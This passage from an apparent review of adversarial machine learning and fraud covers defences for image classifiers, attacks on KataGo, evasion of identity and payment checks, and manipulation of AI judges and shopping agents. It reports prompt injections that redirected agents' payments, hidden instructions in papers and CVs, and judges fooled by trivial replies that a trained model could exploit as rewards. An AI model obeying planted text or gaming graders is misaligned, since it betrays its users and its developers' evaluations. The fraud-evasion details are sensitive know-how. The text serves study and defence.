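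An attacker can therefore prepare without sending the target many test inputs. A forger could train a stand-in for a retailer's image check, alter a photograph until it fools the stand-in, and submit only the result. Blocking accounts after repeated failures does little against someone who makes most of their failed attempts on their own computer. But the forger needs a stand-in that resembles the real check, and the low rates in Szegedy's experiment show that this isn't guaranteed.

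### Training on the worst case

The most successful defence so far is *adversarial training*, in which developers create altered inputs during training and teach the network to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack and reduced the error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise hardly helped, because random noise rarely changes an image in a direction that causes errors.

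Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned adversarial training into a general problem. Let *L* be the network's error on one example, θ its parameters, and *S* the set of changes the attacker may make. The developer tries to find

min over θ of E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change that does the most damage to the current network, and in the outer part, the developer chooses parameters that keep even this damage small. This resembles the game between the spammer and the filter, except that the developer prepares for the worst permitted change instead of predicting what a particular opponent will do.

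Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with *projected gradient descent*. This attack changes an image in many small steps that increase the network's error, and moves the image back to the edge of the permitted range whenever a step goes beyond it. They started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and always reached about the same error. They took this as a sign that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Under their strongest attacks, their best network classified 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a second network classified 89% of handwritten digits correctly. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach".

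### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training gives no proof that a stronger attack won't succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter offer one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the most common label has probability *p*, then no change smaller than

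*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, it gives 1.28, so the *certified radius* is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The guarantee works because changing the image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, the boundary between labels is flat. If 90% of the cloud is on one side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre. Until the attacker moves the centre that far, more than half the cloud stays on the original side and the most common label doesn't change. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

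The radius measures the total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If the attacker changes them all equally, a radius of 0.64 allows a change of about 0.012 per value, or three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius allows less than half a step per value.

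The defender can't know *p* exactly and must estimate it from a sample, as *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) explains. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that *p* is above about 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. If 10,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 1.60, but the defender has to run the network 10,000 times for one decision. The certificate shows only that the answer won't change within the radius, so a wrong answer can have a large certified radius.

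### What robustness costs

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. In its main CIFAR-10 ranking, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 steps. The leading model classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack. It dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. The best accuracy under attack has risen from 46% in 2017, but an attacker can still make the leading model fail on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, the leader classifies 75.22% of unaltered images correctly and 42.66% under attack.

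These rankings don't show how accurate the same network would have been without the defence. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, estimated that accuracy for 186 defended models. The last column shows the average loss of accuracy on unaltered images, compared with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design.

| Images and permitted change | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Mean accuracy, attacked | Mean accuracy lost |
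|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet photographs, up to 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

About half the comparisons use a related design rather than the same one, so these figures are approximate. When Bunzel kept only exact matches, the average loss was between 4 and 14 points.

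If classifiers rely on fragile patterns, a defended network should lose some accuracy on ordinary images, because it has to give up information that helps classify them. This loss isn't inevitable in every task, though. Ilyas and colleagues constructed an example in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison is 99.5% accurate. If every attack on that model succeeded, the RobustBench leader would make fewer mistakes overall only if attacks made up more than about 7% of inputs. Few businesses face attacks that often, but a successful fraud may cost much more than an ordinary mistake, which would make the defence worthwhile at a lower attack rate.

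### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Researchers have proposed many other defences, and most of them looked strong only because the first tests were weak. Biggio and colleagues had already come across one way this can happen. Their neural-network detectors seemed much harder to evade than their linear ones because the networks' scores were almost flat in many places, so the attack had no gradient to follow and its search stopped. When they added a term to the attack that pulled each malicious file towards known legitimate files, the search resumed and evaded the networks too.

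In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found the same problem in published defences. They examined nine defences from one leading conference, and seven worked mainly by making gradients useless. Some of the seven included a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The researchers replaced that step with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient, then tested the altered inputs on the real defence. Other defences made random changes to each input, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The adversarial training defence of Mądry and colleagues withstood their attacks.

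The lesson was that researchers should test a defence with an adaptive attack. Many then did, but often not very well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen newer defences, most of which had already been tested this way. No single method broke all of them, and the attackers had to study how each defence worked.

RobustBench still lists a defense whose small gain disappeared under an attack adapted to it. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a component, added to an already defended network, that ignores small variations of each internal signal around its average. It raised the leading CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adapted attack reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's score. On CIFAR-100, an adapted attack likewise reduced the score from 44.78% to 42.25%. Bunzel's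 comparison, which uses the AutoAttack figures, still describes the modified model as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

To test a defence soundly, an evaluator starts with a threat model and assumes that the attacker knows the defence. The evaluator attacks the whole system, including any step that cleans the input or rejects suspicious cases, and changes the attack whenever it gets stuck. It is a sign of a faulty test if a single-step attack does better than one with many steps, or if an attacker who doesn't know the network does better than one who does. Accuracy should also fall to zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. If it doesn't, the attack is failing for some reason other than the strength of the defence. Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defence is secure, since someone may later think of a better attack. The same standard applies to defences for AI agents.

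### Does this describe real fraud?

Researchers chose small changes partly because such changes are easy to measure and leave the correct label clear. A fraudster usually has no reason to keep a change small. A spammer can rewrite the whole message as long as it still sells the product, and someone faking a refund claim can generate a new picture of torn sheets instead of altering an old one. Invisible changes matter mainly when a person will also look at the input. A network that resists changes of 8 steps per pixel may still fail if someone crops the picture or covers part of a logo.

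In other ways, the standard model gives the attacker too much freedom. It lets them set every input value independently, but malware must still run after the attacker changes it. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of attacks that use PDF files, reports that researchers usually let the attacker only add content, as Biggio and colleagues did. Even then, inserting one object may change several of the features that a detector measures.

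*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) sets out these limits. The attacker needs a practical way to make the change, and the change must survive any cleaning the defender does before classification. The altered program must still do its job and look plausible to a person who inspects it. The researchers met these conditions by transplanting code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, which then evaded the detectors, so the limits make attacks harder to build but don't rule them out.

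Attackers may not need such elaborate methods. The phishing-detector study mentioned earlier comes from *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, who argue that research has concentrated on mathematical attacks while real attackers use simpler tricks. If they are right, a company may gain more from testing its detector on cropped logos than from adversarial training. But the laboratory attacks show how much a capable opponent could do, and attackers will rely on simple tricks only while they work.

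### A superhuman Go program that loses to bad players

The board game Go is a good test of whether a sufficiently capable system would stop making such mistakes, because its rules are fixed and the adversary can only make legal moves. Each player places stones to surround territory and capture the other's stones. KataGo, a free Go program, plays better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo, and described the results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it easily. Its most effective method, the *cyclic attack*, is to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a group of the adversary's stones, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo doesn't recognise that the ring is in danger until it is too late to save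 it. This situation rarely comes up in normal play, so KataGo could become superhuman without learning to handle it.

KataGo's developers responded with a form of adversarial training, in which they started a small share of its practice games, eventually a few tenths of a percent, from positions that contained the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues tested the updated program in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) by training new adversaries against it. One of them beat the strongest version from the end of 2023 in 91% of games with a new trick that got KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones. KataGo examined 512 positions before each move in those games, and the trick worked less well when KataGo examined many more.

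More computation did not solve the original problem. Another adversary used a cyclic attack to win 56% of its games against a stronger version from May 2024, which examined 65,536 positions before each move. Tseng and colleagues also tried repeated rounds of adversarial training and a different network design. Some of these defenses stopped known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained adversary. A human expert also learned to carry out the attacks without a computer's help.

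## How are identity and payment-fraud checks deceived?

KataGo's opponents could only make legal moves, but a fraudster can forge a passport, use someone else's face or set up a fake shop. Banks and payment companies therefore run separate checks, including on who the customer is, whether a payment looks normal and whether the merchant is genuine. Someone opening an account in a false name has to get past the identity check first.

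### Showing a fake to the camera

An online identity check usually has three parts. The customer photographs an identity document, and software decides whether it is genuine. The customer then takes a selfie, which a face-recognition program compares with the photograph on the document. The third part, *liveness detection*, checks whether the selfie shows a real person in front of the camera. It is meant to stop *presentation attacks*, in which someone holds up a printed photo, plays a video on a tablet or wears a mask.

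Passive liveness detection analyses an ordinary image or video. In active liveness detection, the customer has to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Some devices also use infrared light or depth sensors.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 passive programs for NIST on about 20,000 images and videos of attacks and 21,000 of genuine users. The table shows the best result for each type of impersonation in still images. NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well.

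| Attack | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine users are rejected | Genuine users rejected when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen, with its frame visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, zoomed in to hide the frame | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

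These figures overstate how well any single product performs, because each is the best result among 82 programs against one attack, and no program was best against all of them. The mask results also come from only 207 images. Zooming in increased the errors of every program, and an attacker can get the same effect by holding the tablet closer to the camera. Combining the scores of four accurate programs gave better results than the best single program in every impersonation category.

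In a newer test by the US Department of Homeland Security, only one of 12 passive systems met the department's limit for missed attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three of the six active systems met the limit. One of these missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users. Another missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds per customer.

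### Bypassing the camera

An attacker can also bypass the camera with an *injection attack*, which feeds a digital image or video directly into the software. This is often done through a virtual camera, a program that passes off any video as the output of a real camera. Liveness detection then has no paper texture or tablet frame to find. If the check requires a head turn, a live face-swapping program can copy the attacker's own movement onto the stolen face. Ngan and colleagues did not test injection attacks, so their results don't show how well the programs would resist them.

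A company can try to verify that the video came from a real camera, or look for signs that it is a *deepfake*, media generated or altered with AI. Deepfake detectors often do well in laboratory tests but badly elsewhere. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. It measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

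One audio detector's score fell from nearly 1 on its original test data to 0.43, and a video detector's fell from 0.96 to 0.63. Chandra and colleagues report average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their listed scores for the three video detectors give a fall of about 41%. The best commercial products did better, with accuracies of 78% for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings.

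Old training data explains part of the problem. When Chandra and colleagues retrained a free video detector on part of their collection, it reached 75% accuracy, close to the best commercial product. The spam filters in earlier experiments also recovered once they were trained on recent attacks. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites later tests with similar results. In one test, from its 2026 review, simple changes to image quality defeated most free detectors. An identity check has to accept poor images from cheap phones, so it can't treat low quality as proof of fraud.

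Most of these tests used media from the public internet, where faces may be small or share the screen with text. A selfie may be easier to analyse, but the attacker has more freedom to prepare it. It is also unclear how often deepfakes appear in real fraud. Chandra and colleagues cite a fourfold rise in detected cases between 2023 and 2024, but this estimate comes from Sumsub, which sells identity checks.

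### False documents and invented people

A fraudster may be able to open a new account without faking a face, by putting their own photograph on a forged document. Their selfie will then be live and match the photograph, so the forged document is the only thing left to detect.

Selfie matching worked fairly well in the Homeland Security tests, where 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum requirements, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Document checks did much worse, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes, so it was at least three times as likely to accept a fake document as a genuine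 one.

A forged document can also support a *synthetic identity*, which combines real and invented data. For example, a fraudster might use a child's real Social Security number with an invented name and date of birth. A lender may refuse the first application, but the application can create a credit file that makes the invented person look real to the next lender. The fraudster then takes small loans and repays them on time, which raises the credit score just as it would for an honest borrower. After a year or two, they borrow as much as they can and disappear.

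A lender can catch this by checking whether the name, date of birth and number match the records of the agency that issued the number. Without that check, the fraud may never be discovered, because there is no real customer to complain and the child may not apply for credit for years. The lender may record the loss as an unpaid debt.

### Scoring a payment

A fraudster who has an account or a stolen card must still get each payment past a fraud score. The score usually depends on the amount, the time, the device, the merchant and the delivery address, and on how these compare with the customer's past payments. It may also depend on recent activity, such as the number of payments from one card in the past hour. A thief can choose an ordinary amount and a well-known shop, but may not know what the cardholder normally buys.

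Banks train these classifiers on past payments, but many frauds are recorded as honest until the cardholder reads a statement and complains. Suppose cardholders have reported only 40 of last month's 100 frauds when the bank retrains its classifier. The other 60 go into the training data as honest payments, which has much the same effect as a poisoning attack. If the bank waits three months, more labels will be right, but the classifier will have learned nothing from the latest frauds.

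If the bank refuses a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent, and so may have no label for it. A rule that wrongly refuses honest customers can therefore stay in place for a long time, unless they complain or the bank lets a few suspicious payments through to check whether they are fraudulent.

Criminals also use small payments to probe the system. Someone who buys thousands of stolen card numbers doesn't know which ones still work, so they might try a $1 donation with each and save the working cards for larger purchases. The tests also reveal which merchants and amounts get past the score, just as spammers' test messages revealed what got past filters. However, each test may alert the cardholder or the bank. A single small donation looks harmless, so the best chance of detecting the tests is to count payments across cards. A charity that receives 300 donations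 of $1 from different cards in ten minutes is probably being used to test them. A criminal can make this pattern harder to see by spreading the payments over many merchants.

### Why most fraud alarms are wrong

Fraud is rare compared with honest payments, so even an accurate score produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the score catches 99% of frauds but also flags 1% of honest payments. The probability that a flagged payment is fraudulent is

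P(fraud | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

A million payments include 1,000 frauds, and the score catches 990 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest payments. Only 990 of the 10,980 alarms, about 9%, are right. To make half the alarms right at the same detection rate, the bank would have to reduce the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

Under the cost rule from the refund desk, the bank should refuse every flagged payment only if a missed fraud costs it more than about ten times as much as refusing an honest payment. For smaller payments, it may do better to ask the customer for confirmation. A fraudster can attack that check too, for example by phoning the cardholder and asking for the confirmation code.

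Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, reduced false positives from 17.2% to 3.5% by having a language model look up confirmed scams before classifying a message. They tested this on scam messages, not payments. If one case in 1,000 were fraudulent, a 3.5% false positive rate would still produce about 35 false alarms for every fraud.

The 99% detection rate also holds only if fraudsters don't change their methods. If they adapt until the score catches only half of the frauds, it will still flag 9,990 honest payments but only 500 frauds. The share of correct alarms then falls to about 5%, and investigators find it harder to notice the new method among the false alarms.

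### Shops that switch domain at checkout

In some frauds the cardholder makes the payment willingly, so nothing about the card or the device looks wrong, but the shop sends a counterfeit or nothing at all. Payment processors try to keep such shops out by checking a merchant's business details, identity and bank account before issuing a merchant ID. These checks make new IDs hard to get, so scammers often use one ID for many shops.

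In *SCAMMAGNIFIER* (2025), Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues used this habit to trace fake shops. Their software used a classifier to pick out likely frauds among newly registered shopping sites. It then put an item in the basket, went through the checkout without paying, and recorded any visible merchant ID.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Shopping domains collected, May 2023 to June 2024 | 1,155,237 |
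| Domains the classifier marked as fraudulent | 46,746 |
| Domains where the software completed the checkout process | 41,863 |
| Domains that revealed a merchant ID | 5,278 |
| Of these, domains using one large payment processor | 4,484 |
| Different merchant IDs at that processor | 2,790 |

Experts checked 1,000 of the sites marked as fraudulent and found 23 mistakes. The large processor then searched its own records and linked the merchant IDs to 14,394 domains. Ten IDs accounted for more than half of these domains, which suggests a few large operations ran many of the shops.

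Bitaab and colleagues also found 263 fake shops that switched domains during checkout. A customer chose a product on site A, but the checkout button led through site B, which sent the payment request. The processor saw only B, which could look like an ordinary business. Some shops used different intermediary sites on different visits. Judging from the redirects, the researchers think the shops switched domains to hide site A from the processor. They also report that fraudulent merchants kept their official refund rates low by paying customers back directly or giving them store credit.

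Merchant IDs improve detection because they are harder to replace than web addresses. In a test on 497 shops, 86 of them fraudulent, the classifier alone caught 59.3% of the fraudulent shops. Adding a list of known fraudulent IDs raised this to 76.7%, with the same two false positives. The list doesn't help with scammers who have a new ID, or with shops that process cards on their own servers, where an outsider can't see the ID.

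Scammers can also switch domains before the customer reaches the shop. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents pay fake shops, describes a sponsored Google result for a television. The result led to a page that, after about a second, redirected visitors to a fake Aldi store on another domain.

### How quickly do browsers block a bad site?

Browsers warn users about dangerous sites by checking addresses against blocklists. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works for phishing by following 286,237 phishing addresses for five months, visiting each site every 30 minutes, and comparing them with Google Safe Browsing, the list used by Chrome, Safari and Firefox.

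Google's list included only 18.4% of the addresses. The median delay before listing was 5.8 hours, but a few very late listings raised the average to 4.5 days. The median site stayed up for only 5.46 hours after it entered the study, and about 84% of the listings came after the site had gone offline, too late to protect anyone. This implies that the list gave a timely warning for only about 3% of the addresses (16% of 18.4%).

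Redirects slowed detection here too, with Google taking an average of 5.5 days to list addresses that redirected visitors, compared with 2.8 days for the others. Lee and colleagues also found that sites that changed their appearance more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, compared with under two hours for sites that changed once. They concluded that the changes helped sites evade detection, but sites that stayed up longer may simply have had more time to change.

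The study may understate browser protection, because some browsers also analyse the page itself. It covers only phishing sites, not fake shops, which may be harder to list because they don't have to imitate a known brand or steal a password. The fraud may become clear only when the goods fail to arrive, and by then the shop may have taken many payments. Bitaab and colleagues found that about a fifth of the fake shops received their first payment through the large processor within ten days of registering their domain.

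### Forged evidence in claims

After paying, a fraudster can try to get a refund with a false damage claim. Insurers face a similar problem when they settle small claims from photographs. A claimant can generate a picture of a dented car, add damage to a real photograph or change the amount on a repair bill.

The advertised accuracy of a detector for AI-made images may not apply to insurance claims. In Chandra and colleagues' test, 99% of the images that the best commercial detector marked as fake were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. Their published figures imply that about 60% of the test images were fake and that the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of the genuine ones.

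Suppose one claim in 100 contains a fake image. Among 10,000 claims, the same detector would catch 71 of the 100 fakes but also flag about 110 honest claims, so only about 40% of its alarms would be right, compared with 99% in the test. Even this may be optimistic, because Chandra and colleagues included only images with realistic human faces, and the detector may do worse on images of dented cars or torn sheets.

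An insurer would therefore need other evidence before refusing a claim. It can search for earlier copies of the photograph, compare the damage with a repairer's record, or ask to inspect the item. An inspection is much harder to fake than a photograph, but the insurer accepted photographs to avoid paying for inspections.

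## How are systems that rank, grade and recommend manipulated?

An insurer can pay every honest claim, but a search engine can put only one result first. A seller who wants that place has to beat competitors rather than pass a fixed threshold. Honest sellers try to do this too, so a search engine that penalised every attempt to influence its ranking would penalise nearly everyone. A shop may rise in the results by rewriting a confusing product page, which also helps its customers, or by inventing an award, which pushes down more honest competitors.

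People disagree about where presentation ends and manipulation begins. Martinez (2026) argues in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, that a page shouldn't be faulted for trying to be more visible. He would ask whether the text is true, whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning, whether the publisher is open about it, and whether the page contains hidden instructions. One hard case is a publisher who adds a genuine quotation only because software favours quotations. The page passes all these tests but may still take attention from one that answers the question better.

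### From search spam to AI answers

Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them, so site owners repeated popular search terms, a trick known as keyword stuffing. When search engines began to count links from other sites as recommendations, spammers built networks of sites that linked to each other.

Many search services now use a language model to write an answer from several web pages, and site owners want their pages to feature in it. *GEO* (2023) named this practice *generative engine optimization* and reported that it could increase a page's visibility by up to 40%. The experiment used 10,000 queries. For each one, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results and had it write an answer. They then rewrote one of the five pages and compared the results. They measured visibility as the share of the answer's words attributed to a page, giving more weight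 to words near the beginning. Martinez lists the average shares:

| Change to the page | Weighted share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7% |
| Citations added | 24.6% |
| Smoother wording | 24.7% |
| Statistics added | 25.2% |
| Quotations added | 27.2% |

The 40% figure comes mainly from the last row, since 27.2 is about 41% more than 19.3. It doesn't mean that 40% more people will visit the page, because the researchers gave the model the page themselves and didn't measure clicks. They didn't strictly require the added statistics to be true. The five shares always add up to 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose. With added citations, the fifth-ranked source gained 115.1% while the first-ranked one lost 30.3%.

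In the later studies Martinez reviewed, the most reliable influences were a page's relevance and its position in the model's input. General writing tips often failed in new settings, and gains could shrink when competitors used the same methods. Rewriting a page to attract citations could also make it harder for the search service to find. None of the studies showed a lasting effect, across several services, on whether a page gets found.

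Site owners can also easily mistake chance for success. In one study of four services over 45 days, the sources cited for the same prompt on different days overlapped by only about 34% to 42% (shared sources divided by all sources cited on either day). A site owner who checks once before a rewrite and once after therefore learns very little about whether the rewrite worked.

Software can tailor web pages to generative search engines automatically. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes software that infers which features a search engine favors from the pages the engine uses, then trains a model to rewrite other pages to match.

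Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) computed a string of text that, when added to a product's page, made a language model more likely to recommend that product. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) describes an earlier study in which specially written pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. Each seller had a reason to attack, but as more sellers did, the assistants recommended everyone's products less often.

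### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another, because human grading is slow and expensive. Some public benchmarks work this way, and a high score is good publicity, so developers have a reason to cheat.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every question. It ranked top on three benchmarks, with a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval figure includes a correction that stops models from winning just by writing longer answers, but this didn't stop the null model. Anyone who read the responses would have noticed the trick, and the researchers present it mainly as a proof of concept. They warn that a cheat could use a language model to write deceptive responses that are harder to notice.

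Much simpler text can also fool an AI judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models that check answers against a reference solution often accepted a lone colon, or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", as a correct answer. This is a particular problem when developers use the judge's marks as training rewards, because the model being trained can learn to produce the phrase instead of solving the task.

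Authors and job applicants can also hide text in their documents to influence the model. White text on a white background is invisible to a human reader, but software that extracts the document's text passes it to the model with everything else. In July 2025, journalists reported that some research papers contained hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for a favourable review. An applicant can similarly hide an instruction or a list of invented qualifications in a CV. An instruction to use a recognisable phrase is enough to catch reviewers who break a rule against using AI, so hidden text doesn't need to ask for praise, though an author might defend it as a trap of this kind.

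### What AI shoppers prefer

An AI shopping agent compares products and may then buy one without asking the customer. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock shop built to find out what influences the agent's choice. The researchers showed the agent a page with eight products in two rows of four and had it pick one for a typical person. They made 500 random versions of the page for each of eight product categories, varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

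They described the results with a standard model of choice, in which each product *j* has an attractiveness score *U*ⱼ:

P(agent chooses *j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / sum of exp(*U*ₖ) over all eight products

If a badge adds β to a product's score, the probability of choosing that product rises from *p* to

*p* exp(β) / [1 − *p* + *p* exp(β)]

For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06 to a product's score. This multiplies the odds that the agent chooses the product by exp(1.06), or about 2.89, so a product it would otherwise choose 10% of the time is chosen 24.3% of the time (0.289/1.189). The table shows how three changes affect a product that starts at 10%.

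| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The same model gives the price increase that would cancel out each advantage. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller who received the badge could charge 92% more without losing sales. Moving from the bottom row to the top would offset roughly a doubling of the price with Claude and GPT-4.1, but only about a 17% increase with Gemini.

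All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the right-hand side. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when the agent received a plain text list instead of a page. Gemini had favoured the bottom row until Google replaced a preview version with the official release. An update like this could change which sellers do well even if the sellers change nothing.

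Allouah and colleagues also had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent. The sellers in these tests did nothing dishonest, as the model was told not to invent features. On average, the rewrite raised the product's market share by between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer. Three-quarters of the tests showed no statistically significant effect, but some of the others showed a large one, up to 23.6 points for an iPhone cover with Gemini as the buyer.

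An agent can reasonably trust a badge or a high rating, because both may reflect quality. A seller can't normally award itself the shop's badge, but it can write that its product is popular. To measure the value of such a sentence in money, Buecheler and colleagues showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, several of which, including GPT-4o, date from 2024.

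Six of the tested conditions differed widely in strength, although each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal. The price increase needed to cancel out their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For a $100 pair of headphones, that is an increase of $1.60 for the weakest sentence and $21.40 for the strongest.

Some of this effect comes from presentation alone. A product described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" had one of the largest premiums over one described with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

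### Fake credentials and first offers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulated a market with AI agents on both sides. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a particular dish and has outdoor seating. It would search the listings, exchange messages with the restaurants' agents, and pay for one of the offers it received. The larger simulations had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A second set of simulations used building contractors instead of restaurants.

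The researchers tested manipulation by putting false claims in a business's description. One restaurant claimed a Michelin Guide listing and a James Beard nomination. Other versions included a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers, a warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants, or prompt injections.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, although a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injections often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business, and fake credentials and popularity claims also won it extra payments from the two open models.

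The agents that resisted false claims still strongly favoured the first offer they received. Across the models, the third offer rarely won. The results were most balanced when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, but even then the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer every time in some conditions. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving its service or lowering its price.

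This bias may also explain why agents did worse when they had more options. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, although GPT-4.1 and Gemini clearly preferred certain positions in the mock shop. A model that passes an order bias test in one setting may still fail in another.

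### Do newer models have the same biases?

No one appears to have rerun the mock shop or the Microsoft market on 2026 models, but newer studies have tested similar biases in other ways. In *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, a model must resist the first-offer effect before its other preferences can be measured.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) studied how AI agents choose tools, such as a weather service or an email sender, from descriptions written by the providers. The main experiments used two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini. Adding four kinds of praise without any checkable claims to a tool's description increased the share of choices in which the models picked it by about 43 percentage points. When the descriptions were identical, the models chose the first tool listed about 72 percentage points more often than the second. In a less controlled experiment,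 Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite bias, choosing the first tool only 21% of the time.

Praise never made the models choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when a tool's numerical limit was too low for the job, praise raised how often nano chose it from 16% to 51%. When Wang put the limits in separate fields and removed the praise, nano chose the right tool 88% of the time, up from 49%.

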